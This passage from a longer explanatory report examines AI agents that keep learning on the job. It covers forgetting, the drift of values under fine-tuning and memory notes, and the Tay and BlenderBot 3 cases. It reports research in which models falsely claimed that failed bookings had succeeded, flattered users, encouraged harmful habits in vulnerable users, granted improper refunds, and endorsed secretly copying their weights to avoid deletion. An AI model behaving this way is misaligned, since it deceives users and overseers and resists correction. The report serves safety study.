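Other tests of self-distillation have gone less well. It lowered average success in the UC San Diego and Apple experiment, and when a model had to learn changed facts from Wikipedia, it halved the score on the facts that hadn't changed. *iSDFT* (2026) suggests this may be because the original method treats the teacher's answer as the complete solution, which in effect maximizes plasticity. *iSDFT* makes the strength of the teacher's influence adjustable. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that self-distillation and copying are both effective for a single task, with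 an error term that reflects a trade-off between accuracy on the task and keeping earlier knowledge. These methods get more learning for each unit of forgetting, but they don't remove the trade-off.

### A test with 397 billion weights

The test closest to the scale of leading models comes from Thomson Reuters, the news and legal information company. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, retrained all the weights of Qwen3.5-397B, a downloadable Chinese model, for work in law, tax and journalism. They used existing methods to limit forgetting: they rehearsed old skills, penalised large changes and ran a small set of tests throughout training to catch any decline. They found that large models rarely collapse as small networks did in 1989 and instead lose particular abilities slowly, which is harder to notice.

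| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Legal tasks for agents | 70.6 | 85.7 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 |
| Maths | 94.9 | 94.0 |
| Factual accuracy | 76.2 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |
| Average of 24 tests | 73.0 | 78.5 |

Scores rose on 20 of the 24 tests, including many outside the target subjects. Chen and colleagues report mild forgetting only in coding, but factual accuracy also fell, and a robustness score dropped from 66.7 to 60.3. More than half of the rise in the average comes from two tests, one on long documents and one on political neutrality. Without them, the average gain is about 2.9 points. Even so, these results rule out catastrophic forgetting.

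The final training run cost less than $450,000, and developing the model took three months from the first experiments with Qwen3.5-397B. The whole project cost about $40 million, mostly for reusable research and engineering that took much longer than three months. Thomson's result is good evidence that a shared model with checked updates is technically feasible, but much weaker evidence for live learning, because people chose the data, watched for damage and decided when to stop. Thomson also went through this process only once. Losing four points of coding skill is tolerable once, but a model that lost four points every month would soon be useless for programming.

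### Sutton's cure and the overhang argument

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" by combining two methods. The first gives each weight its own step size, which the network learns, so that most weights hardly change when a new example arrives. The second has the network keep creating new units and testing whether they are useful, as continual backpropagation does.

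The invoice network suggests why he wants both. Suppose it adds a unit that is active only for mismatched invoices from suppliers other than the steel company. If that unit's weight has a step size of 0.5 and *w*₁ has one of 0.001, nearly all the learning happens in the new weight. The other suppliers' score climbs to 1, while the steel score rises only to 0.002. Finding that unit and those step sizes automatically is difficult in a network with billions of weights.

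The published evidence so far covers only part of this question. Dohare and colleagues showed that continual backpropagation preserves the ability to learn, but their tests didn't measure forgetting. Javed thinks a developer would have to train a new model from scratch, rather than apply the new algorithms to an existing one, so that the model learned its step sizes along with its knowledge. He expects the results to be worse than today's models at first. Sutton hopes to combine the pieces in the next couple of years.

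His big world hypothesis also implies that forgetting can't be eliminated, because a network far smaller than the world can't keep everything it learns. *Nested Learning* similarly treats forgetting as a natural result of compressing experience into a limited space. The realistic aim is a network that keeps what it still needs and forgets what it doesn't, such as the terms of a supplier that went out of business.

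Some people expect a sudden jump in ability once models can keep learning without forgetting. They argue that models already have vast knowledge in their weights and learn quickly from context, but cannot transfer what they learn in context to their weights. In their view, a method for doing so would release abilities that models already have. This is sometimes called a "continual learning overhang". Self-distillation is an early method of this kind, and researchers have improved on full fine-tuning quickly, which gives the argument some support.

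But the improvements since 2025 have been partial and have come from several different methods, which suggests steady engineering more than the discovery of a single missing piece. Notes have also reduced the overhang. In the UC San Diego and Apple experiment, an agent that reread its transcripts gained far more than one that only trained its weights, so adding weight training to an agent that already rereads would help less than adding it to a model that remembered nothing. The jump could still be large for skills that are hard to convey in text.

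### Choosing what to learn

Liu told Transformer that even the new designs depend on people to supply neatly prepared training data. A system that learned as people do would have to gather examples from its own experience and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Nobody had demonstrated this when he spoke in January 2026, and better retention wouldn't give a system these abilities.

Retention can even make bad feedback more harmful, because a network that never forgot would keep false corrections along with valid ones. Suppose the invoice agent gets 6 of its 300 invoices wrong each week and the clerks correct half of those mistakes. If the clerks also wrongly "correct" 1% of the 294 good decisions, the agent receives about three valid corrections and three false ones each week.

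More data helps with both noise and forgetting. Javed points out that Cursor combines data from many users into each large update, but a firm with six corrections a week can't do that. It could collect corrections for several months or have someone check each one, but either would lose much of the speed that makes on-the-job learning attractive.

### Serving models that keep changing

The methods that best prevent forgetting can be awkward to run for many customers. In Hope, almost all the weights can change during a session, so a company would lose the efficiency of sharing one set of weights among many users. It would also have to compute weight updates while answering questions, which is unnecessary with a frozen model.

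Sparse memory takes less storage because the company needs to keep only the slots that have changed. In Lin and colleagues' model, a slot holds 1,024 numbers, or about 2 kilobytes at 16 bits each, so an update to 500 slots takes about 1 megabyte. After 1,000 updates that each changed different slots, one customer's memory would reach about 1 gigabyte, compared with 2.6 gigabytes for a whole model of that size. An adapter stays the same size however long it trains, but everything it learns has to fit in that space, so new lessons can overwrite old ones.

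## Whether an agent's values survive what it learns

An agent that keeps all its skills as it learns may still start to behave worse. A developer who checks only whether each update has weakened bookkeeping or coding skills could miss that the model has stopped refusing to help with fraud. Nobody can read a model's values from its weights, so researchers measure its behavior, such as whether it refuses harmful requests and tells the truth.

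Learning can damage an agent's conduct in three ways. New training can overwrite safety training as a side effect. A narrow lesson can change the model's general character. Feedback can teach an agent to please people, or to game whatever its owner measures, instead of doing the job well. Its conduct can also drift even if its weights stay fixed, because it acts on the lessons in its notes.

### Refusals that wear away

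Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning could compromise a model's safety even when the user didn't intend it. People chose the training data in that research, but an agent that learns from its own work produces much of the data itself. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agents stay safe.

One of the systems Shao and colleagues studied, Absolute-Zero, is a model that sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. They trained two small Qwen models this way for 200 steps, testing them with harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses fell gradually, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level. That model had begun as a base model without the usual safety training,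 so its share had less room to fall than a commercial assistant's would.

An agent that taught itself to operate a computer changed more obviously. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions it used to refuse and clicked on phishing websites it used to avoid. If the invoice agent lost the same caution, it might accept a forged email asking it to change the steel supplier's bank details.

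### Narrow lessons and a changed character

Sometimes a model learns one bad habit and then behaves badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes that nobody had asked for. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

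The rate depends on which questions are selected. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that GPT-4o's rate was 6% on a broader set of 48 questions.

Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. The misaligned models in Betley and colleagues' study mostly still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained instead to accept such requests didn't become broadly misaligned. A model whose character had changed could therefore still pass a test of refusals.

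The apparent intent behind the training examples seems to matter more than their content. When users in the training data requested insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, the model behaved normally on the standard questions. One explanation is that a model has already learned from human writing what reckless or malicious characters are like, and that training on unrequested security holes strengthens its tendency to act like one.

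Nadaf tested this explanation on a model with 14 billion weights. He gave the model identical text twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The pattern of differences was similar across four unrelated subjects, and it was present before any harmful training. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the untouched model raised them to as much as 45.4%. But blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the behaviour it was being trained on.

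Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four models. Strengthening a single pattern in previously well-behaved models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns, they found stories about villains and domination.

Few firms would train an agent on deliberately harmful work, so a study of harmless errors is more relevant to ordinary learning. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on slightly wrong mathematics to over 60% after training on the most absurd. Training on correct answers had no such effect.

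They then taught the model one false fact at a time, using 12 recent events. To measure how far it still believed the truth, they used a probe, which scores how true a statement seems from the model's internal activity:

$$b = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma}$$

The two averages are the probe's scores for true and false statements about the event, and σ is the spread of its scores on unrelated text. All the trained models output the false fact, but those with a higher *b*, which still represented it as false, were more misaligned. The correlation between *b* and misalignment was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. Presenting the false fact as part of a coherent story reduced misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, apparently because the model came to represent it as true.

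This suggests a risk for any system that stores corrections in its weights. If the oven maker's clerks correct the agent without explaining the corrections, it may learn to give answers that it still represents as wrong. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested false facts. They didn't test true events from after the model's original training, which are mostly what a working agent would have to learn.

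Learning a believable new fact can also change how an agent acts. In *Learning New Facts Can Change LLM Behaviour* (2026), a researcher trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 invented documents about a 2027 report that classed some advanced AI systems as moral persons. When the model then answered 50 questions about an AI that had stolen its user's bitcoin, it sided with the AI in 38% of its answers, up from almost none before the training.

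The researcher also had another AI question the model at length in seven scenarios. When asked about AI welfare, which the report didn't cover, the model called itself a moral person, and in one conversation it endorsed secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion. In five workplace scenarios, including one in which it could stop its own shutdown, it behaved much as it had before training. The remaining scenario was hard to interpret because the model kept inventing tool calls.

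The researcher notes that it is unclear whether the model's values changed. The model may have valued moral persons all along and only come to believe that AI systems were among them. Protecting the trained values wouldn't prevent that kind of drift, since a model with the same values can act differently when its beliefs change.

### Measuring character with persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which measure a trait such as flattery inside a model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method. Software prompts the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and records its internal activity, a long list of numbers called *h*, each time. The persona vector is the difference between the averages:

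$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Suppose *h* had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for flattering answers and (1, 1) for frank ones. The vector is the difference, (2, 0). If an update moves the model's average on neutral questions from (1.2, 1) to (1.7, 1.4), the average has shifted 0.5 in the flattering direction, a quarter of the distance between frank and flattering. The developer could retrain the model, or subtract a quarter of the vector from its activity whenever it answers.

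Chen and colleagues found that movement along a vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much the model then showed the corresponding trait. They also proposed using the vectors to screen data before training. Such screening matters for live learning because a developer needs a warning before an update takes effect.

The vectors worked less well at screening single facts in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiments. They distinguished false facts from true ones, but they did not distinguish the version that caused more misalignment from the one that caused less. Ordinary content filters did worse. They flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, although they caught 76 to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. A developer also has to choose the traits in advance, so the vectors can miss a change nobody anticipated.

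Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that they could predict a fine-tuned model's alignment scores from the model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning. This gives evaluators another way to anticipate damage and might show them where to look first.

### What user approval rewards

People sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show how training on approval can turn a slight bias into a strong habit. In a simple case, suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim with probability *p*, and agreeing earns Δ more reward on average than correcting the user. Training of strength β changes the probability to *p*′, where

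$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\beta\Delta}.$$

If *p* is 10%, Δ is 0.2 and β is 5, the model ends up agreeing with 23% of false claims. Doubling β raises this to 45%, although users' preferences haven't changed.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model was supposed to book a flight but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, it acted as a therapist, and only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage theirs, while giving everyone else proper advice.

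The invoice agent could learn something similar if the firm rated it by how rarely a clerk had to step in. Every suspicious invoice it passed to a clerk would then lower its rating, and approving a fraudulent one would look like good work until someone found the fraud.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users and designed their feedback to be exploitable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports milder evidence from three collections of human ratings of AI answers. Raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

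OpenAI found in April 2025 that a mild preference can still cause trouble at scale. According to its *Expanding on Sycophancy*, an update to GPT-4o that month added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they may have led the model to flatter its users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company released the update because of good ratings in a trial with real users.

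OpenAI had trained and tested the new GPT-4o checkpoint before releasing it, much as it would under a shared model with checked updates, so the model wasn't learning live. The tests missed the model's flattery because nobody had told the testers to look for it, and the trial relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem.

### Notes that change conduct

Shao and colleagues also tested agents that learned only in text, and some of the changes in behavior were larger than those from training. They left the weights of a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B unchanged and had it work through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, writing down the strategies it found useful. With those notes in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4% without them, and produced working malicious code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%.

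A customer service agent changed after a single incident, unlike the models that trained themselves, which had declined gradually. Its behavior was stable for about 60 rounds of simulated conversations, and then it began giving refunds it shouldn't have. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings.

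Leading models are vulnerable as well. Shao and colleagues gave seven of them records in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, then a new case where the shortcut was harmful. Several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases, and none did so without the records. The researchers wrote the records by hand to mislead the models, so the figure doesn't measure how often an agent's own records would mislead it.

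Even accurate notes about a person can affect a model's judgment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user's profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average across 14 models. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), biased memories made every model tested use its tools worse, even when only a small fraction of the retrieved memories were biased. Neutral memories did little harm, so the problem was the content of the memories rather than the extra text.

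In the experiment on moral personhood, putting a summary of the invented report in the prompt produced more sympathy for the thieving AI than training on thousands of documents did. However, research on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog found that models gave up prompted beliefs under pressure but kept beliefs trained into their weights through direct challenges and long reasoning. If both findings hold more widely, a bad note will often change an agent's conduct faster than a bad weight update, but the change will be easier to reverse by argument.

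### Finding the damage and undoing it

Bad lessons are easier to trace when they are stored as text. A firm can look for them by removing a note and rerunning the case, as in the example of the double freight charge. *DriftGuard* (2026) partly automates this search. It compares what an agent does with and without a memory, and uses the results to train a faster model that estimates a memory's risk before the agent acts. But the tests used memories that attackers had planted, which may be easier to identify than lessons the agent drew from its own work.

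The cause is harder to find when it is a series of small edits. A clerk's note to accept freight differences under £50 from the steel supplier might become "accept small differences from the steel supplier" after one summary and "accept small differences" after another. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes regularly comparing an agent's notes with a record of the original events that the agent can't alter. The oven maker could restore the £50 limit from such a record if it included the clerk's first message.

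Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules also helped in Shao and colleagues' tests. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

Once a model's weights have changed, restoring an earlier checkpoint is the only dependable repair. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took 24 hours, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. Removing a disposition while keeping the rest of what the model learned is much harder. Nadaf tried three ways of editing a disposition out of the weights after training, and none worked.

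Further training on good examples can make a model look repaired when it isn't. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When instructed to format its answers like computer code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often. This rate is still low, so the later training had removed most of the damage, but what remained appeared mainly in contexts that resembled the insecure-code training.

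Suppose evaluators collect 800 answers to questions that all contain the cue. At a misalignment rate of 0.41%, they have a 96% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. If only eight of the questions contain the cue, and the model gives no misaligned answers without it, the chance is about 3%. Evaluators of a learning agent therefore need to know what it has been learning from, so that they can write tests that resemble that material.

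### Safety data in every update

Developers can mix good examples into each update instead of adding them afterwards, but this has similar limits. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversation. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when it had to format its answers like code. A model trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes likewise behaved well until a question mentioned fishing or the sea.

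Safety data protected even less against bad feedback. Williams and colleagues increased it to as much as 75% of the training data, and the model still learned to encourage vulnerable users, while scoring better on standard safety tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking experiment, this stopped the trained model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model began discouraging people from travelling instead, which was harder to detect.

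Filtering can fail even when the data contain no words. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers and removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned. If Patel's proposal to merge what many copies learn involved training the central model on text the copies produced, one misaligned copy could influence the rest through work that looked harmless.

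Training a model on its own answers reduces forgetting, and it also seems to reduce this kind of damage without eliminating it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that explained the behaviour. When they later repeated that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own false answers, and 21.6% of the time if another model had written them.

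### Whether experience could improve conduct

The same mechanisms can also make an agent more honest. If users rewarded honest corrections as much as they rewarded agreement in the earlier example, Δ would be −0.2, and the model would go from agreeing with 10% of false claims to about 4%. Some real feedback does favour less agreeable answers. In the collection of ratings that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found least biased, raters tended to prefer such answers when users made unsupported claims about themselves. That collection sampled people in five countries to represent different values.

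Work may provide better feedback than conversation because real-world results eventually correct some mistakes. An accounts department wants to know about a duplicate invoice even if the news is unwelcome. In the UC San Diego and Apple experiment, agents had learned from their transcripts to skip checks, and reinforcement learning restored those checks. This made the agents more diligent, but diligence is only one part of good conduct, and the training depended on an automatic grader that had the correct result.

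Learning accurate information also seems fairly safe in the experiments so far. Models that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained on true facts gave concerning answers at the same rate as before, and models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on secure code remained well behaved. The danger seems to come more from particular kinds of lessons and rewards than from learning itself, but a firm can't assume that everything its agent learns will be accurate.

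### Evidence from long use

None of these experiments followed an agent through months of ordinary work. Shao and colleagues' longest runs were 200 training steps and 100 simulated conversations, and most research on emergent misalignment compares a model before and after one round of fine-tuning. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations in which conduct diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, though no single step showed a detectable anomaly. The invoice agent would reach that number in just over three weeks, but the survey gives the figure only as a rough estimate, because experience in real work may be much more or less varied than in the simulations.

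Most evidence from real use comes from individual failures. GPT-4o learned to flatter users from a mixture of rewards that included their ratings, Cursor has seen a model game its reward, and users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay got it to post abuse within a day. These cases show that feedback from users can make a deployed model behave worse. They don't show how often this happens, because agents that don't get worse are rarely reported.

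## What Tay and BlenderBot 3 show about learning from live users

Tay is the usual example of a chatbot that its users corrupted, but most of the abuse it posted seems to have been text that users told it to repeat, which requires no learning. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, nevertheless classifies the case as poisoning, in a record reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*. A textbook chapter, eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*, likewise describes malicious users manipulating Tay's learning process. Meta's BlenderBot 3, released six years later, is much better documented, and its weights didn't change while the public was talking to it.

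### Tay's sixteen hours online

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and two messaging services, Kik and GroupMe. Tay imitated a 19-year-old American woman, for an audience aged 18 to 24, and Microsoft described it as research on conversational understanding. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* reports that it learned language from anonymised public data and material written by comedians. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would also record its conversations to tailor its replies to each person. According to Walker (2016), one of its developers told BuzzFeed that "the more you talk to her the smarter she gets". Neither report explained what would change inside the system, or whether one person's conversation could affect the replies another person got.

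Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). A thread about Tay appeared on the message board 4chan at 11:00. For almost six hours, 4chan users tried to provoke the bot more or less at random, and got some laughs but did no lasting damage. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would copy whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on 4chan, and people began dictating racist slogans to Tay. Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, roughly 100 a minute, which was too many for its staff to check.

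Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. Its first statement, quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), called Tay a "machine learning project" and attributed some of the inappropriate replies to its learning. A spokesperson then told eWeek (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*) that some users had coordinated to abuse the bot's "commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had tested Tay against many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". He didn't say what the oversight was, but Engadget's *Microsoft shows what it learned from its Tay AI's racist tirade* (2016) took it to be Tay's repeating of users' words.

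### How much of the abuse Tay had learned

A chatbot can post abuse because a rule makes it repeat a user's words, or because its original training data contained similar sentences. It has learned the abuse from its users only if earlier conversations changed what it says in later ones.

There is good evidence that copying was the main cause of Tay's objectionable tweets. The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer looked at tens of thousands of its tweets for flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) and found that the objectionable ones were "almost always dictation". Trolls often took screenshots that left out the instruction to repeat, so the bot seemed to be speaking for itself. The Verge also searched the tweets and attributed many of the nastiest to copying, and The Guardian thought this was true in most cases. But nobody seems to have published a count, so the percentage is unknown.

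Thomas at first believed that the dictated text had also entered Tay's language system, where the bot could reuse it. He withdrew this claim the same day, after he searched for later tweets using the text and found none. He suspected that "repeat after me" was a rule left over from an early stage of development. Fortune (2016) argued that it was deliberate, since older chatbots had repeated people's words to keep them talking. Thomas had no access to Tay's code, so his account of how it worked is an informed guess.

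Some of Tay's offensive replies were certainly not dictated by users. When a user asked whether Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied that it was made up. A bot trained on public text could have produced both replies in its first hour, so they don't prove that Tay learned from users, though they are often treated as proof. Thomas thought the Gervais answer looked like an ordinary garbled sentence from a large body of text. eWeek wrote that Tay began by parroting users and ended by generating its own abuse. That change could reflect learning, or users asking more provocative questions as the day went on. Microsoft could have settled the matter by asking the morning and night versions of Tay the same questions.

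A bot with frozen weights and the same rule would also have posted the dictated tweets, so Tay is better evidence about giving strangers a command than about letting a model learn from them. Learning from strangers can still go wrong. Thomas quotes a developer whose chatbot turned racist a day or two after he switched it on. He checked his logs and traced the change to one especially vitriolic person. After several months of other conversations, the bot was much less racist but still relapsed occasionally. This is only an anonymous comment on a web forum, but it describes what people usually assume happened to Tay.

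### BlenderBot 3 and its visitors

In August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. The model had 175 billion weights, about 58 times as many as its predecessor. It could search the internet and keep notes about the people it talked to. Visitors could give each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down and say whether a bad reply was off-topic, nonsensical or rude.

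Meta trained BlenderBot 3 in large successive batches and did not update it online, according to a footnote on the first page of the technical report, *BlenderBot 3* (2022). What a visitor typed could change the notes about her, and so the replies she got, but not the weights that served the next visitor. In the terms used here, BlenderBot 3 was an early shared model with checked updates. The launch announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), made this sound like live learning by saying that the more people interacted with the model, the more it learned from its experiences.

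BlenderBot 3's data collection was only partly opt-in. Visitors had to accept terms that allowed Meta to release selected conversations for research. After that, the website shared a conversation unless the visitor unticked a box, which stayed on the screen throughout.

Offensive replies were circulating within days. On 8 August Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, wrote that they were "painful to see" but that public demonstrations were necessary for building robust systems. She reported that a quarter of participants had given feedback, covering 260,000 of the bot's messages. They had flagged 0.11% of these as inappropriate, which would be about 290 messages. The rate in the technical report is 0.16%, and 0.04% for a much smaller version of the model. Because the weights were fixed, visitors can't have trained the model to write the offensive replies, which came from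 its earlier training, from what it found online, or from what people had said to it in the conversation.

The rates were low partly because few people flag anything. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed the conversations up to mid-November and found that visitors had flagged 0.10% of replies as inappropriate, while paid reviewers who read a sample judged 1.1% to be inappropriate. The visitors' flags were also often wrong, or at least disputable. The reviewers rated as good 46% of the replies that visitors had flagged as inappropriate.

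### Telling helpers from trolls

Meta's researchers expected some visitors to teach the bot badly on purpose. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested how much harm these visitors could do. Simulated users each labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learned from 200 of their labels. It misclassified 4% of new messages when every user was honest, and 31% when half of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

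The filters tested all start by splitting the labels into several parts and predicting the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others. The simplest filter removes any label that disagrees with the prediction, which reduced the error rate to 19%. The best one first discards everything from users whose labels disagree with the predictions too often, then removes individual suspicious labels from the rest, which reduced the error rate to 12%. Even knowing exactly who the trolls were would only have reduced it to 8%, because removing their labels leaves less data to learn from.

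Another of their methods, which got the error rate to 15%, shows why a person's record helps. It scores each label by

$$\text{score} = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{f}_{\text{other}},$$

where *f* is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label, and the second term uses the average of *f* over that user's other labels. Suppose α is 0.5 and the classifier is unsure about a message, so that *f* is 0.6. If the label comes from someone whose other labels average 0.9, it scores 0.75. The same label from someone who averages 0.2 scores 0.4, and a cut-off of 0.5 would remove it. Ju and colleagues also tried this kind of scoring on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3. It picked out the troll-like ones better than judging each message by itself.

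The filters did badly against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who submit only subtly toxic messages and mark every one as safe. Without any filter the error rate was 21%, and the filter that had worked best elsewhere raised it to 28%. This may be partly because no honest user had labelled messages of that kind, so the classifier had no correct labels to compare with the trolls' false ones. The researchers also did not test whether errors would build up over repeated rounds of learning, which a system that kept learning from the public would go through.

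### Retraining on the public's conversations

In 2023 Meta used the conversations to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Xu and colleagues classed about 60,000 of the 228,000 conversations they studied as adversarial, meaning a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages. They admit this threshold is fairly arbitrary. The paid reviewers rated 83% of the bot's messages good, but only 66% of the humans'. In the adversarial conversations, 23% of what people wrote was inappropriate, compared with 2.4% of what the bot wrote.

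Experiments on a version with 3 billion weights confirmed that copying the visitors was a bad idea. Xu and colleagues compared several ways of using the same conversations and scored the results with a reward model, a separate program that predicts whether people would call a reply good.

| What Meta added to the training | Replies scored as good |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% |
| Everything the visitors wrote | 79.0% |
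| Everything the bot wrote | 84.2% |
| The bot's replies, with visitors' thumbs up and down | 85.1% |
| The bot's replies, judged by a reward model trained only on visitors' thumbs | 89.5% |
| The bot's replies, judged by the full reward model | 90.4% |
| The same, with a second round of training | 94.5% |

The last two figures overstate the method's benefit, because the same reward model chose the training examples and scored the results. In a fairer test of the full-sized model, people judged replies in 213 conversations that had been harmless up to that point. They rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good and 0.4% inappropriate, compared with 85.3% and 1.3% for the original. Visitors to the website also gave the new model more thumbs up and slightly fewer thumbs down.

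Much of this improvement depended on people Meta had chosen and paid. A reward model trained on about 94,000 reactions from visitors matched reviewers' judgments 80.7% of the time, or 82.0% after a filter removed suspicious users. One trained on only 23,000 ratings from paid reviewers matched them 88.8% of the time. The comparison favours the paid ratings somewhat, since similar reviewers also supplied the test ratings. Still, adding the public's feedback to the paid ratings raised the figure only slightly, to 89.2%.

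Learning to give replies that people liked didn't make the small model safer either. In the most hostile conversations, its share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues then replaced each unsafe reply with a polite change of subject and trained the model on these replacements. When every replacement used the same sentence, the model changed the subject constantly and its score for good replies dropped to 39.7%. They fixed this by varying the wording to fit the topic and by training the model not to use such replies in harmless conversations. It then gave safe replies 99.6% of the time in the most hostile conversations, and its score for good replies was back at 90.4%. Meta had learned from the public's conversations where the model failed, but the researchers had to decide what it should say instead.

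Meta may not have needed the public even for that. The newsletter Import AI (2023) pointed out that the researchers hadn't compared the real conversations with AI-written ones, which might have worked just as well. If artificial users are good enough, a developer can get some of the benefits of learning from use before it releases a model.

### Learning from colleagues instead of strangers

How people treat a chatbot depends heavily on where they meet it. Before launching BlenderBot 3, Meta tried it on a few people who came through an advertisement. They were much less hostile than the visitors who arrived after the press coverage, many of whom wanted to talk about divisive politics or Meta's chief executive. In LIGHT, an earlier game in which people earned points for playing a character well, most players behaved well. Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce had talked with millions of people in China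 since 2014, and some reporters called it the "nicer" bot, according to Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*. The proportion of trolls among BlenderBot 3's visitors is therefore a poor estimate of the proportion in a workplace such as an accounts department.

The oven maker knows who its clerks are. It can ask a clerk why she rejected an invoice, and she could lose her job for sabotaging the agent. It can also build up a longer record on each person. If three clerks make six corrections a week between them, each will have made about 100 in a year, whereas Ju and colleagues' filters had ten labels from each simulated user.

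But a filter designed for trolls could do harm in a small office, because it treats disagreement as a sign of bad faith. The first clerk to explain that the steel supplier includes freight in its prices contradicts everything the agent has seen. Among thousands of users, others would soon back her up, but in an office with three clerks the filter might discard a correction the firm needs. It would be better to have a supervisor review the correction.

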